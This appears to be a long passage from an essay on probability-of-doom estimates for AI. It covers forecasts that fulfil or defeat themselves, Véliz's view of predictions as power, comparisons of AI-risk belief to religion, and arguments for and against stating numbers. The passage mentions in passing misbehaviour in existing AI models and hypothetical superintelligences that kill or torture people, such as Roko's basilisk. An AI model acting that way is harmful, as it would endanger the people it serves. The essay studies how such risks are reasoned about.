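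Deference can spoil a group's estimate even when everyone is honest. Suppose two people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first writes 1,000. The second, an expert, was going to write 5,000 but sees the first guess and sensibly compromises on 3,000. The written guesses average 2,000, while independent guesses would have averaged 3,000. The written average is lower because the first guess counts twice, once on its own and once through the expert's compromise.

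This may have happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is suspiciously close to 5%, but the superforecasters' median was far lower, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling if stating it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the outcome less likely.

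The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), discusses both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, she recalls that Muhammad Ali predicted "no contest" before fighting Joe Frazier in 1971. Véliz says this motivated Frazier to fight harder than ever, and he won. Nobody can know whether he would have lost otherwise. In a podcast conversation about the book, also titled *Prophecy*, Véliz and Green (2026) consider software that screens job applicants. If most employers use similar software and it rates someone as unemployable, nobody hires that person, and the rating then looks accurate.

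Predictions about AI could be self-fulfilling in a similar way. When the head of an AI company says that rivals will never slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company won't either, and all of them keep racing. A low p(doom) can also mislead. Someone may say 5% because they expect humanity to take great care, but listeners who hear only the number may decide that care is unnecessary.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this makes a single number awkward. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody takes precautions and 10% if everybody does, and that precautions increase in proportion to the p(doom) that experts announce. If *s* is the announced figure, then

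actual risk = 0.40 − 0.30 × *s*

Suppose the risk of doom is 40% if people take no precautions, and each percentage point in the probability experts announce prompts precautions that lower the risk by 0.3 points. Announcing 40% then lowers the risk to 28%, while announcing 10% lowers it only to 37%. The announced probability matches the resulting risk only if experts announce about 31% (0.40/1.30).

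When AI companies compete, either of two announced probabilities of doom may turn out to be correct. Suppose the risk is 10% if the companies are careful and 40% if they race, and each company does what it expects the others to do. Either figure would be accurate if everyone believed it, so someone who wants only to be accurate has no reason to announce one rather than the other.

Yudkowsky prefers probabilities that are conditional on what people do, which avoid this problem. The estimate "40% without precautions and 10% with them" stays true in both examples, however listeners react.

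Most people have too little influence for their stated probability of doom to affect the risk. One defender of p(doom) estimates that the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their own best and worst future choices. Critics reply that people act in groups, as voters do, and that a community's statements can matter even if one member's don't. The effect should be largest for heads of companies and governments and for big donors. According to the Cosmos Institute, effective altruists have directed hundreds of millions of dollars to reducing existential risk from AI, and their largest funder used subjective probabilities to weigh it against causes such as global health. Stated probabilities can therefore influence spending, though nobody has measured whether that spending has raised or lowered the risk. If no catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings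 were mistaken or whether people prevented it by heeding them.

### Véliz on prediction and power

Véliz argues that there are no facts about the future, because it doesn't exist yet. She thinks a prediction is a speech act, J. L. Austin's term for using words to do something, such as making a promise, even though it sounds like a description of the world. She told Warburton, in *The best books on Prophecy*, that predictions are closer to "veiled commands". Someone who says there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students not to study computer science.

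Véliz tells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window. Louis first asked the astrologer how long he would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, so Louis called off the murder. Véliz thinks technology executives use predictions in much the same way. An executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything wants people to buy AI. She advises listeners to ask who benefits if they believe a prediction, and to treat the prediction as an invitation to defy it.

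Véliz is also suspicious of warnings about extinction. She told Green that people use the existential threat as a "trump card" to justify dangerous measures, citing philosophers who have argued for total surveillance to prevent it. In Dave Troy Presents' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz*, she argues that talk of killer robots distracts from the danger that AI will help authoritarian governments.

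Véliz's account fits a sales forecast better than a warning. An executive gains if people believe the forecast and make it come true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and they say so to prevent it from being built. They are asking for the defiance that Véliz recommends. She takes an example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that arguing with a would-be murderer about whether the victim should live makes no sense, and that the right response is to rescue the victim. Campaigners against superintelligence believe they are attempting a rescue. Véliz accepts that a prediction can be a warning, but her advice to be sceptical of prophets would make a sound warning less effective.

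Even a sincere warning can help bring about what it describes. Véliz points to Oedipus, who heard that he would kill his father and marry his mother, left home to avoid it, and so met his real parents. Someone who fears dangerous AI may likewise speed up the race by founding a company to build it safely before anyone else does. Véliz finds it bizarre that some executives say AI might destroy humanity and still promote it as hard as they can. Their warnings may also advertise how powerful their products are, though this doesn't apply to campaigners who want everyone to stop building AI, since they have no product to sell.

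Campaigners still gain attention, donations and influence over laws if people believe them. Véliz would call that power too, since she writes that even sincere predictions can become "power moves". In his review of her book for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), Martin Cohen asks whether people who try to stop tyrants from bombing civilians are wrong to care about worldly power. If they aren't, seeking influence through a warning isn't wrong in itself.

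A warning also isn't false just because the speaker benefits from being believed. A seller of fire alarms may be right that a building is unsafe. Véliz makes a forecast of her own when she tells Green that we are "very far away" from AI much smarter than people, and companies that want less regulation would benefit if the public believed her. Her question about who benefits is a good reason to look closely at the arguments on both sides, but it can't replace those arguments.

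### Whether to drop the number

King wants people trying to reduce AI risk to stop using the term "P(doom)". King argues that campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping their probability estimates in academic settings. King also argues that the term makes "doomers" look like a single group, so opponents can dismiss all of them as soon as one makes a bad argument. King suggests that people first get used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

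A reader of King's essay gives an example of how stating a probability of doom can hide what people disagree about. Alice says 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob says 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone. But Bob also thinks there is a 95% chance that humanity will lose control, and accepts this for the sake of progress. The two agree about what is likely to happen and disagree about whether it is acceptable, but someone who saw only their numbers would think the opposite.

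Another critic, who is also very worried about AI, objects that stating a number hides the evidence behind it. A lifelong pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, then lower them to 9 to 1 after studying a promising safety technique. Someone who asks only for the pessimist's p(doom) hears an alarming 90% and doesn't learn about the new evidence, which favours survival by 11 to 1. The critic would rather people shared that kind of evidence.

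Defenders answer that "How likely is AI to kill everyone?" is a fair question that deserves an honest answer. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a way to start talking about reasons, but concedes that the term "p(doom)" isn't particularly worth spreading. Vague words can hide disagreement, since an AI researcher and a climate scientist may both call a risk "high" when only one thinks their children will probably die of it. Critics reply that a vague answer at least doesn't sound more exact than it is.

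The host of a debate programme that asks every guest for a p(doom) claims that the question yields about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It identifies the guests, more than a third of the total, who either give a figure outside the range from 10% to 90% or dispute the idea of giving one. A split of one-third to two-thirds gives 0.92 bits, which supports the claim. The host found the question useful in a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said more than 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%, because the gap seemed to explain why they wanted different policies. The question is also the programme's tagline, so the host has a reason to defend it.

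Whether a guest falls inside that range is one bit of information. That bit doesn't distinguish Tegmark from Ball, who are both outside the range, and it gives no reason to care whether someone says 20% or 25%. It also depends on both speakers meaning the same event, but Alice and Bob meant different events.

Yudkowsky would instead ask people what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Alice and Bob would then have to say what they want done, and would discover their real disagreement. But the commenter who complained about evaporative cooling points out that this question is ambiguous too, because it leaves open whose policy is meant. One person might answer with a treaty at the United Nations and another with a rule for a national regulator, and they could misunderstand each other just as easily.

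## How far the comparison with religion holds

Critics who compare AI-risk reasoning to religion make at least three different complaints. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. *Is rationalism a religion*, an essay on LessWrong, is about the rationalist community, whose members share admired texts, regular meetings and a mission to save the world. Tim Harford objects to the numbers, describing a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates. Each complaint could be right while the others are wrong, since a solitary researcher could hold an apocalyptic belief, and a club could trade estimates of the chance of rain as a ritual.

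### Judgement, salvation and AI

Long before newspapers reported on p(doom), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end times in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three features in both: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the belief that people would live there in purified bodies.

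In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compared books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil and give people glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and people to copy their minds into machines, live forever and even recreate the dead. They relied on evolution and the exponential growth of computing rather than God's plan. Of the robotics enthusiasts Geraci surveyed, 30% had read at least one such book, but many people he met at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed these ideas.

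The parallels are close, and Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest". But Moravec and Kurzweil promised immortality and thought it was inevitable, whereas someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks neither doom nor salvation is inevitable. Geraci wanted people to notice how religious ideas affect public debate and funding, "whether or not they are plausible". He wasn't trying to find out whether the predictions were true.

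The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both hope and fear about AI by attending a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and by following discussions on LessWrong. The conference speakers looked forward to a future without suffering. On LessWrong, Singler found despair, especially over Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures simulated copies of everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying it had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Some users compared the thought experiment to Pascal's wager, or to what they had heard about sin at Sunday school.

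The episode is good evidence that people without religious beliefs can reason their way to something like hell and be frightened by it. We can learn little about p(doom) from it, because the usual argument for AI risk doesn't involve a machine that punishes anyone. Singler argues that people who judge the predictions only by whether they come true miss their moral commentary on the present. Like Geraci, she was not testing the predictions.

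Singler and Watts (2024) suggest in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* that people can view the whole field of AI as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a sudden transformation of the world. They compare it with groups that predict the second coming of Christ, because human-level AI always seems to be in the future. This was a fair description for decades, but more recently AI has reached several milestones well before most forecasters expected.

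Thelot finds six stages that recur in millenarian stories and matches them to AI.

| Stage | Christian end times | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Sin and suffering | Frail bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | The Book of Revelation | Technology will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | Disasters and social collapse | Job losses and upheaval |
| A threat to everyone | The Antichrist | A misaligned superintelligence |
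| Rescue | Christ returns | Researchers solve alignment |
| Utopia | The Kingdom of God | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the AI column combines the hopes of people like Kurzweil with the fears of people like Yudkowsky, so few people believe all of it. The stages also fit real dangers. Thelot's examples of a threat and a rescue include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one to test a way of diverting them.

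Religion News Service points out a narrower similarity, which is that both kinds of prediction tend to be conditional. At least some people will survive if they are faithful, or if they align AI with human values. But a person's own beliefs wouldn't determine whether they survived AI. Success or failure at alignment would affect everyone, including those who had laughed at the danger and those who had warned about it.

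### A movement with texts and meetings

*Is rationalism a religion* is about the rationalists, a movement that grew up around LessWrong and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. The essay says that rationalists revere a few texts and authors, focus intensely on the end of the world, use their own jargon and have produced schisms and cults. It concedes that their beliefs about AI aren't supernatural, and that they are supposed to abandon those beliefs if the evidence goes against them. But it argues that people who expect technology to let them live happily for ever must feel much as Christians do about heaven, and it questions why it matters whether a belief is supernatural if the effect on people's emotions and behaviour is the same.

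People can test claims about machines, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether beliefs about AI risk are true. Commenters also replied that most movements have admired texts, meetings and a mission, and that people have called many other things religions, including environmentalism, liberalism, capitalism, Apple and the operating system Unix. Some of these are well founded and others aren't, so calling rationalism a religion doesn't show whether it is well founded.

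One commenter asked what anyone would do differently after deciding that rationalism was a religion. A sensible answer is that they would watch for problems common in close-knit religious groups, such as excessive deference to a founder. Such problems would be a reason to give less weight to estimates that members copy from each other, but not to those of most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey.

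### What Cade Metz and three insiders said

Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, discussed these questions with Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor and Zack Davis while writing a book about the rationalists. Vassar once ran the organisation that became MIRI, and Taylor used to work at MIRI. Davis, who published the exchange, has known the community since 2008.

In a 2021 podcast, Metz said that because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis objected in an August 2025 email that people who don't know what will happen can still give probabilities, as weather forecasters do, and that others can track whose are more accurate. Davis added that in relativity the future is just another region of spacetime, which is "there" even though we can't see it. Davis's objection doesn't depend on this claim, since people can give useful probabilities whether or not the future is already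 fixed.

When the four met that October, Metz compared the danger from AI to the chance that a brick would fall on his head as he left home. He said the brick exists, but a dangerous AI may not. Davis and Vassar answered that a brick falling just as he steps outside is hypothetical too. They were right that people can give probabilities to things that may never exist. But Metz identified a real difference, because people have seen bricks fall and can count the deaths they cause.

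Metz then asked for the probability that AI would kill him that day. Taylor made a rough estimate by supposing that superintelligence would arrive within 100 years and was equally likely to arrive on any day. That gives a 1 in 36,500 chance of it arriving that day, which Taylor would multiply by the chance that a superintelligence would kill Metz. If that chance were 50%, the answer would be 1 in 73,000. Taylor admitted that the assumption wasn't exactly right, and Metz objected that he had asked about that day, not the next century. Metz had a point, because people know much more about the current day than about an average day in the next 100 years, and no AI they knew of could kill everyone. Vassar replied that the killer would be an AI they didn't know about, but Davis thought a secret laboratory was unlikely. Taylor's figure was probably too high, but Metz could see what to dispute because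 Taylor had stated the assumption behind it.

Of the three insiders, only Vassar came close to treating the future as predictable, saying that the probability of AI killing everyone was "essentially certainty". Davis said only that they didn't think the probability was low. Taylor said that nobody knows what future AI algorithms will be, and that people should study existing systems instead of assuming a general theory applies to them. Davis and Taylor both criticised *AI 2027*. Davis expected to be alive in 2027, and warned that false alarms about present systems could discredit warnings about a danger that might still arrive years later.

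Metz asked where the comparison with religion breaks down. Taylor answered that rationalists try to defend their claims from generally accepted scientific premises. Davis said that anyone can read their texts and check whether they appeal to experiments or to divine revelation, but conceded that arguing about what the texts really mean is like religion. Metz noted that insiders often make the comparison themselves and then get upset when he reports it. Davis had said that the movement turned into a "doomsday cult", while insisting that "doomsday is still real". Davis's two statements are compatible, since a group can behave like a cult and still be right about a danger.

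Davis and Vassar disagreed about why Yudkowsky became more influential than Kurzweil. Davis argued that Kurzweil's promises fit the comparison with religion much better, so if that likeness attracted people, Kurzweil should have gained the larger following. Davis thought Yudkowsky became more influential because people in Silicon Valley found his reasoning credible. Vassar thought that Kurzweil had the better record of predictions, and that demand for apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than anyone's record of correct predictions. Both explanations fit Yudkowsky's success, so his following is poor evidence for or against his arguments.

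Taylor also gave an example of the deference that critics worry about. Around 2016 and 2017, many people in the community talked as if they had a special mission to save the world, and a leading member told Taylor that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally.

### Amodei and Mowshowitz

Some people who fear AI also make the comparison. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He still took the danger seriously and thought it was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. He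 also said that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence.

People who don't fear AI also use religious language about it. National Catholic Reporter describes such language as increasingly common in Silicon Valley, where people talk about merging with AI as well as about the destruction of humanity.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called Amodei's phrase an ad hominem attack that lowers people's status without answering them. He thinks that anyone who hears religion in a plain argument about physical consequences is engaging in "low-level pattern matching", and that powerful AI will sound like science fiction because it would be so strange. Mowshowitz also turned the charge around, pointing out that the investor Marc Andreessen, an opponent of AI regulation, had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", and that Amodei, whose company is named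 Anthropic, had opened his essay with a scene from the science-fiction film *Contact*.

These examples show how easily anyone can find religion or science fiction in an opponent's words. Amodei separately argues that the most confident pessimists assume an AI will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data. Mowshowitz says that this misrepresents the pessimists, and quotes Yudkowsky's answer that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as one whose only goal was to make paperclips. Calling either side religious won't settle this disagreement about how AI systems work.

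### Whether failed prophecies are evidence

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Every date that has passed was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the methods behind them. But the list can't show how often such warnings are right, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

Suppose the list is the right reference class anyway. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has happened *s* times in *n* trials:

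(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After 200 trials with no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/202 chance of success, or about 0.5%, which is slightly above the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100. This is only a prior, and someone who then found evidence 20 times as likely in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't should raise their estimate to about 9%. A critic who wants to stay near 0.5% therefore still has to examine the evidence about AI.

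The choice of reference class affects the probability estimate more than the arithmetic does. A critic within the effective altruism movement describes the warnings as messianic claims that a god-like being is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will enjoy heaven on earth if they prepare correctly and perish if they don't. Such claims have rarely been correct, so the critic starts from doubt but accepts that specific evidence about AI could change someone's mind.

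Someone replied with three other cases, in which a listener who relied on the record of failed prophecies would have ignored a real danger. In 1942, a physicist warns that atomic weapons are coming, in ten years or a hundred, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec ruler that strangers have arrived in giant boats, and the ruler knows that his priests have often warned that the sun might not rise and have always been wrong.

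The person who replied chose these cases because the dangers turned out to be real, so they can't show how often warnings are correct. The physicist was only partly right, since atomic weapons arrived within three years but humanity hasn't gone extinct. Unlike a preacher, though, the physicist relied on physics that other people had tested. People who warn about AI are somewhere in between. They can point to measured progress and to misbehaviour in existing models, but nobody has a tested theory of how these would lead to extinction.

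Another participant distinguished the threat of AI from its promise, since history contains many disasters like the conquest of the Aztecs but hardly any arrivals that brought heaven on earth. This gives more reason to doubt Kurzweil's predictions than Yudkowsky's, because a p(doom) depends only on the threat.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by a student of philosophy and religion, compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists. In one review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten got the amount about right. AI researchers, by contrast, have repeatedly promised too much. Japan's government spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in disappointment in 1992. The essay concludes that Toby Ord was wrong to give AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within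 a century and climate change only about 0.1%.

The climate scientists' record is clearly better. But the AI researchers mostly erred by predicting capable machines too early, and forecasters in 2022 made the opposite mistake. Neither error shows whether people will be able to control a capable machine. The essay accepts that AI could be very dangerous. It gives 95% confidence that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones, but leaves open how much this should reduce their credibility.

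The resemblance to religion counts against a warning only if false warnings are more likely than true ones to have it. A likelihood ratio can show how much it counts. As an invented example, suppose 80% of false warnings about global catastrophe follow the plot in Thelot's table, and so do 60% of true ones. The ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which would lower a p(doom) of 20% to about 16%. True warnings of a great danger will often follow the same plot, because they too describe a threat and how people might escape it.

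An idea's origin doesn't make it false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. Astronomers later found strong evidence for it in the faint radiation that fills the sky. Someone who believes in AI doom only because the story feels familiar has no good reason to believe it, but others may have one.

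The comparison can still help people find mistakes. If a familiar story makes a single god-like machine easier to imagine, people may neglect less dramatic possibilities, such as humans gradually losing economic and political power to many ordinary AI systems. They can correct for this by thinking harder about those possibilities.

### Ritual or working estimate

Some critics object to the way people use probabilities, whatever they believe about AI. In the comments on *Is rationalism a religion*, its author told a commenter that talk of p(doom) and "updating" (revising a probability in light of evidence) was a "cultish and religion-like" use of mathematical language. The commenter answered that every field has its own vocabulary, and added that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in the movement, at first thought Bayes's theorem might be important to teach and then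 found that it wasn't. A group that held the theorem sacred would probably have kept teaching it.

A critic of effective altruists suspects that many of them revise probabilities to belong, or to feel in control of their doubts. The critic would trust the practice more if people agreed how much a given piece of evidence should change a given credence. This suggests that observers can tell a ritual from a working estimate without guessing at motives, by checking whether the number changes with evidence, whether anyone scores it, whether the speaker loses something by being wrong, and whether a different number would lead to a different decision.

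Revising a prediction isn't enough to distinguish it from a religious one. The Millerites, an American religious movement, expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844. When he didn't, many of them settled on 22 October instead. *AI 2027* also revised its dates, but it moved them both later and earlier, in response to published measurements and before the dates had passed. Carlsmith likewise doubled an estimate after finding that it was inconsistent with other beliefs. Alexander's 20% looks more like a habit, because he saw a reason to lower it and left it unchanged.

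Forecasters get scores for short-range predictions but not yet for a p(doom), and most people who state one lose very little if they are wrong. Giving up a career to work on AI safety is a real sacrifice, but religious believers make sacrifices too, and the sacrifice is the same whether the belief is right or wrong.

A bet would depend on the outcome, but someone who expects doom within ten years can't collect winnings afterwards. They could instead take $100 from a sceptic now and promise to pay back $200 if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone with a p(doom) of 90% should accept, because they expect to repay only $20 on average. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% should refuse, because their expected repayment is $160. Few people who quote a p(doom) make such a bet.

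Large donors have used some estimates to choose between causes. Other estimates don't affect any decision. A party guest who says 15% might behave the same way if their estimate were 30%. That doesn't prove the number is a ritual, because people often have honest opinions they never need to act on.

By these tests, forecasts of AI progress over the next year are working estimates. A p(doom) meets some of the tests if it comes with reasons and changes when they change, but the numbers people exchange at parties usually meet none. Harford's description therefore fits those party conversations better than it fits Carlsmith's six steps.

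A defender of updating told the critic that the practice "may as well be a ritual", but that nobody should dislike a ritual that helps people track reality. This is a good answer wherever the help can be measured. Rounding superforecasters' estimates, for example, makes them less accurate. If events that a forecaster puts at 67% happen 67% of the time, rounding to 70% adds 0.0009 (0.03²) to the average Brier score. The loss is tiny, but it means the second digit contained information. Nobody has shown that the second digit of a p(doom) does, so there is no evidence that someone who says 17% knows more than someone who says 20%.

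## Deciding with one number, a range or none

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI without knowing whose p(doom) is right. They could use a single best guess, a range of probabilities, or a method that doesn't need agreed odds. The choice matters most for expensive policies, since a cheap precaution can be worthwhile at almost any p(doom).

### The case for stating a number

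In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander imagines a team of experts who study every plan for reaching Mars and report that people probably won't land there by 2050. Nobody would object to that report, even though the team has no mathematical model. But a space agency might prepare differently for a 5% chance of a landing than for a 25% chance, so it will want to know how unlikely a landing is. Words like "very unlikely" are too coarse for this, since they describe both reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, which would require overturning known physics. The team could define a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, or it could use percentages.

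Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, makes a similar point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what they understood by various expressions of probability, and their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss what governments should do if AI risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

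Critics answer that a percentage makes the speaker sound better informed than they are. Alexander replies that a probability describes only the balance between outcomes, and that listeners have to ask separately how much the speaker knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose results somebody has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". The chance of heads is 50% each time, although we know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. A plain "no" can also be based on very different amounts of evidence. People can give that answer when asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of good studies, or whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it.

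The coins do differ in how much one toss changes the odds of the next, and this matters for decisions. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. After a single head, the chance that the next toss is also a head rises from 50% to 82%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. Someone who can wait for another toss before betting should therefore treat the coins differently. A p(doom) of 10% likewise doesn't show whether next year's research could move it to 1% or 50%, which a government would want to know before doing anything irreversible.

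Alexander's strongest evidence comes from forecasters such as Samotsvety, a team that has won forecasting contests. An oil trader who uses the team's numbers, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over many such questions than one who uses random numbers. A critic who refuses to call 17% a probability could call it a "shmrobability" and would still have reason to use it. Alexander gives his own "shmrobability" of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. But the trader trusts Samotsvety because of its record, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

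People who won't state a probability still have to act, and their actions can imply one. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million and believes that a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If it refuses to spend $2,000 per person on the programme, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%, because 0.002 × 0.10 × $10 million is $2,000. An observer can infer this only by knowing what the government believes about the programme, because a government that refuses for fear that the programme will backfire reveals nothing about its p(doom).

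### Odds that guarantee a loss

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, gave another reason to state credences and check them against each other. A person whose credences break the rules of probability can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Maya gives a 10% chance that the first AI disaster to cost more than $10 billion will happen before 2035 and result from misuse, and a 10% chance that it will happen before 2035 and result from a malfunction. We'll assume that these are the only possible causes and that it can't have both. When someone asks for the chance of any such disaster before 2035, she says 15%, although her first two answers add up to 20%.

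A bookmaker now offers tickets that pay $100 if a given prediction comes true. Maya considers $10 a fair price for a ticket on misuse, $10 for one on malfunction and $15 for one on either. She buys the first two for $20 and sells the bookmaker the third for $15, so she is $5 down before anything happens.

| What happens | Maya's two tickets pay | Maya owes the bookmaker | Her final result |
|---|---|---|---|
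| A disaster from misuse | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| A disaster from a malfunction | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| No disaster | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

De Finetti proved that anyone whose fair prices break the rules of probability can be trapped this way. Later work showed that people whose prices obey the rules are safe from it. Few people meet such a bookmaker, but Maya's mistake could also lead her to spend too much on preventing two particular disasters, or too little on preparing for disasters in general. She can find the mistake only if she writes the numbers down.

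The argument doesn't show which numbers are right. Someone who gives doom 0.1% and survival 99.9% is as coherent as someone who gives doom 99% and survival 1%. The argument also assumes that Maya will buy or sell a ticket at the same price. If she would pay at most $5 for any of these tickets and sell one only for $25 or more, the bookmaker couldn't guarantee that she loses money, even though she has no single probability for any outcome.

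### Holding forecasters to account

Hickman uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine to show how numbers help people follow a changing risk. In December 2021, Foreign Policy reported that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". A reader would have struggled to combine these statements. Over the same period, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

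Unlike the phrase "distinct possibility", these forecasts can be scored. Their Brier scores are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, so the first two were worse than answering 50%. Hickman's example is therefore better evidence that forecasts can be checked than that they were accurate early on.

Another of Hickman's examples contains a mistake that supports the case for numbers. One person has a p(doom) of one in a million and another has 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would move to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. Hickman explains the difference by saying that the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. But by Carlsmith's rule about foreseeable changes of mind, a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand requires a current p(doom) of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times what the first person stated. Nobody could have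 noticed this mistake if the two people had said "almost impossible" and "quite possible" instead of giving numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that repeating the 2022 forecasting tournament might give different results. Hickman thinks this is an advantage, since forecasts should change when the evidence does. Hickman also suggests giving less weight to people who keep being surprised by AI progress. That is sensible for forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

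Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object only to using these forecasts in public policy, because a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 3%" isn't one that a reasonable opponent has to accept. This is a good argument against relying on a bare number, and it applies equally to a minister who calls the risk "serious" without giving reasons.

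Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, while they would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times lower. People can hear the same percentage and disagree about whether it is large. In this case, though, the disagreement was clear because Khan gave a number. If she had said only that she was an optimist, they might have thought she agreed with them.

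### Ellsberg's urn

Alexander's rule gives the same probability to a coin we understand and a process we don't. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each of the following bets pays $100 if it wins.

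| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers A because it is more likely to win must think red more likely than black. C and D are the same two bets with yellow added as a winning color, so that person should also prefer C to D. Ellsberg reported that many sophisticated people kept their choices after he explained this, including Leonard Savage, whose own theory the choices contradicted.

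Imprecise probability can explain these choices. It represents a belief by a range or set of probabilities, so the credence in black is the whole range from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person might compare the bets by their lowest chance of winning. Bet A is then better than B (1/3 against 0), and D is better than C (2/3 against 1/3). Someone who followed Alexander would instead treat black and yellow as equally likely, give each colour 1/3, and have no preference within either pair of bets.

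### Joyce and Elga

The philosopher James Joyce argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that vague evidence should produce vague credences. People who adopt a single number on poor evidence act as though they had information they lack.

Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might spread their credence evenly over every possible bias, which gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But this also commits them to treating every number of heads in the next 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, so they must give at least 90 heads a chance of 11/101, or about 11%. Nothing they know about the coin supports that figure. Anyone who turns ignorance about AI into an exact p(doom) takes on similar commitments about the steps that lead to doom.

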